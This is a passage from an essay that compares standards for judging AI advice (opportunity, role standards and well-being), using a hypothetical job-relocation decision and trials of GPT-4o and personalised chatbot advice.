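Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already use role standards more than they admit. When people compare an AI system's replies to help train it, they usually judge which reply is more helpful, truthful or harmless, not which one they would want for themselves. Their answers are therefore better described as evidence about a standard than as preferences for the system to satisfy.

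Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest several duties for an assistant. It should not assume it knows what the user wants, or apply preferences from one context to another without good reason. For example, a user who always books the cheapest flight may not put money first when deciding where to live. When a choice is hard, the assistant should remain agnostic about which option is best and help the user make an informed decision. It should respect the user's values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and let those values develop without manipulating them. It should also respect the preferences and values of other people, including the partner in this case.

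On this view, relying on advice would be appropriate if the adviser had met the standards of its role. Manipulative advice would fail even if the person was happy with it later. The role standard partly resembles rules for how preferences form, but it also gives the assistant a duty to the partner that does not depend on how much the user cares about that person.

The assistant still needs some idea of how this person weighs achievement against closeness to know whether the choice is hard for them. At a weight of 0.425 the options are almost level, and the assistant should remain agnostic. At 0.70 moving is clearly better by the person's own values, and an assistant that insisted the choice was too close to call would be unhelpful. An assistant can often tell whether a decision is close without knowing the exact weight, though. The assistant must also distinguish manipulation from acceptable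 influence, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that this is not obvious.

### Who sets the standards?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by an AI system to negotiate its standards. They think people with different values can agree on norms that benefit them all, even without agreeing on how to live. They also think anyone affected should receive a justification they cannot reasonably reject.

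People may not agree on norms either. One person may want an adviser to defend the absent partner, while another thinks this is outside the adviser's role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that developers could use norms that people would agree to if they negotiated. They add that people who disagree can use different systems where a system hardly affects anyone except its user, and that agreeing on norms should be easier than agreeing on a single scale for comparing everyone's preferences.

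The last reply is persuasive for rules against plain faults, such as hiding a recruiter's payment. The other replies work less well for the job offer. The partner has a large stake in the conversation, so letting the user pick a system that ignores the partner does not resolve the disagreement. An imagined agreement has the same weakness as a purified preference, because if real people could settle on several norms, somebody has to choose which one to attribute to them. The company that built the adviser will often make that choice, and it may benefit if people come back for more advice.

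### How people's lives go afterwards

One could also judge advice by whether the people who receive it end up better off, regardless of the user's ranking or the adviser's conduct. Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested this in the trial described at the beginning, in which about three-quarters of the people who discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o said they had followed its advice. A control group discussed hobbies.

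The researchers combined ten questionnaires, on subjects such as depression, anxiety and mood, into a single well-being score. Participants answered them before the conversation, immediately after it, and two to three weeks later. The table shows how the change in well-being differed between people who received personal advice and those who discussed hobbies.

| When measured | Difference in well-being | 95% interval |
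|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Two to three weeks later | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 |

Talking about a personal problem was therefore slightly worse for well-being at first than talking about hobbies, and no better a few weeks later. At the later date, people who followed the advice had improved 0.11 points more than those who did not, but this difference was 0.17 points among people who had only discussed hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to make changes are more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

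Giving GPT-4o participants' personal details and answers to earlier questions raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 percent. Well-being at follow-up was 0.05 points higher than with advice that was not personalised, but personalised advice was no better for well-being than talking about hobbies.

Even among people who described their problem as very severe, 62 percent said they had acted on GPT-4o's advice. The researchers found no clear link between whether people followed advice and how consequential or hard to reverse it was. If reliance is appropriate only when it improves people's lives, these results give little support for relying on AI advice so readily.

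These results do not show that the advice was useless. Everyone in the trial talked to an AI system, so the trial cannot show how people would have fared without a conversation. Two or three weeks is also too short to judge a move to another city. And good advice could lower well-being at first, if the conversation made someone face how unhappy their partner would be.

Longer use can have effects that a single conversation does not reveal. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (*Tailored to you*, 2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with an AI system every day for five days. The system remembered earlier conversations with one group, had survey-based profiles of a second, and was not personalised for a control group. Over the five days, all three groups became more willing to take the system's advice and found it more competent and useful. Personalisation made no difference to how close people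 felt to the system, how much they regretted sharing information or making decisions, or how capable they felt in general.

After the first conversation, people in both personalised groups were less willing to take the advice than the control group. The researchers suggest that people may be put off by a system that seems to know them too soon. But the memory system had no earlier conversations to draw on yet, so its instructions to personalise may have caused the difference.

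Akbulut and colleagues did not report a general measure of well-being, but one of their results bears on how people's lives go. By the end of the study, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Comfort with asking people had fallen in the control and memory groups but not in the survey group. The study had no group that used no AI, so it is hard to be sure that the conversations caused the fall. If they did, someone could receive good advice about the job and become less likely to discuss the next decision with a friend. A test of whether each recommendation fits the person's values would miss that loss.

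### Does measuring well-being avoid the problem?

Well-being measures let researchers find out whether someone is depressed or lonely without knowing how they rank the two cities. One person cannot both move and stay, but researchers can randomly assign people to different advice and compare the groups. If one adviser persuades people to move and another persuades similar people to stay, each group may approve of its own choice, yet one could still be much lonelier.

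But satisfaction depends partly on what people expect and care about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who argued that people's preferences adapt to what is available. Someone with few prospects may learn to want little and then report being satisfied. Self-confirming advice can have a similar effect, because someone persuaded that careers matter more than closeness may rate a lonely but successful year more highly than they would have before.

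Researchers can reduce this problem by asking about symptoms and everyday feelings instead of overall satisfaction. They then have to combine the answers. Suppose that moving raises the person's score for work by 3 points and lowers their score for companionship by 2. If work has a weight of *v* in the total, the overall change is

3*v* − 2(1 − *v*) = 5*v* − 2.

Moving improves well-being if *v* is above 0.4 and reduces it if *v* is below 0.4. Choosing *v* is much the same problem as finding *w*, except that the researcher now sets the weight. Luettgau and colleagues used a statistical method that extracts one common score from the pattern of people's answers to ten questionnaires. That is a sensible way to summarise the answers, but it does not establish how heavily work should count against companionship in this person's life.

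Averages also hide differences between people. Advice to move could help most people who receive it but harm someone who depends heavily on their partner. A person may accept a less happy life for something they care about more, such as looking after an ageing parent. A defender of well-being could say that this person is making a mistake, but would have to argue that happiness should come first, which can't be shown by a trial.

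### Three verdicts on the job offer

The three standards differ most clearly when the system does something questionable. In the table, the person is torn between moving and staying, and the system has the facts right.

| What the system does | Opportunity | Role standards | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests asking about remote work | Good, because it may add an option | Good, because it helps the person choose | Good if people who work remotely do well |
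| States that moving is clearly better | No objection if the person can still decline | Fails, because the choice is hard | Depends on how life in the new city goes |
| Manipulates the person into wanting to move | No objection if the options stay the same | Fails | May pass if the person does well |
| Never mentions the partner | Fails only if this hides an option | Fails, because other people matter | Depends on whose well-being counts |

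Role standards are probably closest to what most people expect of an adviser, and they are the only standards here that directly rule out manipulation. The person can also check whether the advice meets them before acting on it, whereas data on how their own move affected their well-being would come too late. Evidence from other people's moves could be available in time, and a good adviser should use it.

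Suppose researchers found that people who leave a reluctant partner behind are usually lonelier a year later. If advice were judged only by average well-being, advice to stay might then be better even for someone whose weight on achievement is 0.70. An adviser that followed Sugden would look for ways to make a return possible. An assistant that met Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' standards would report the finding, explain how far it applies to this couple, and let the person decide how much loneliness to accept for the career.
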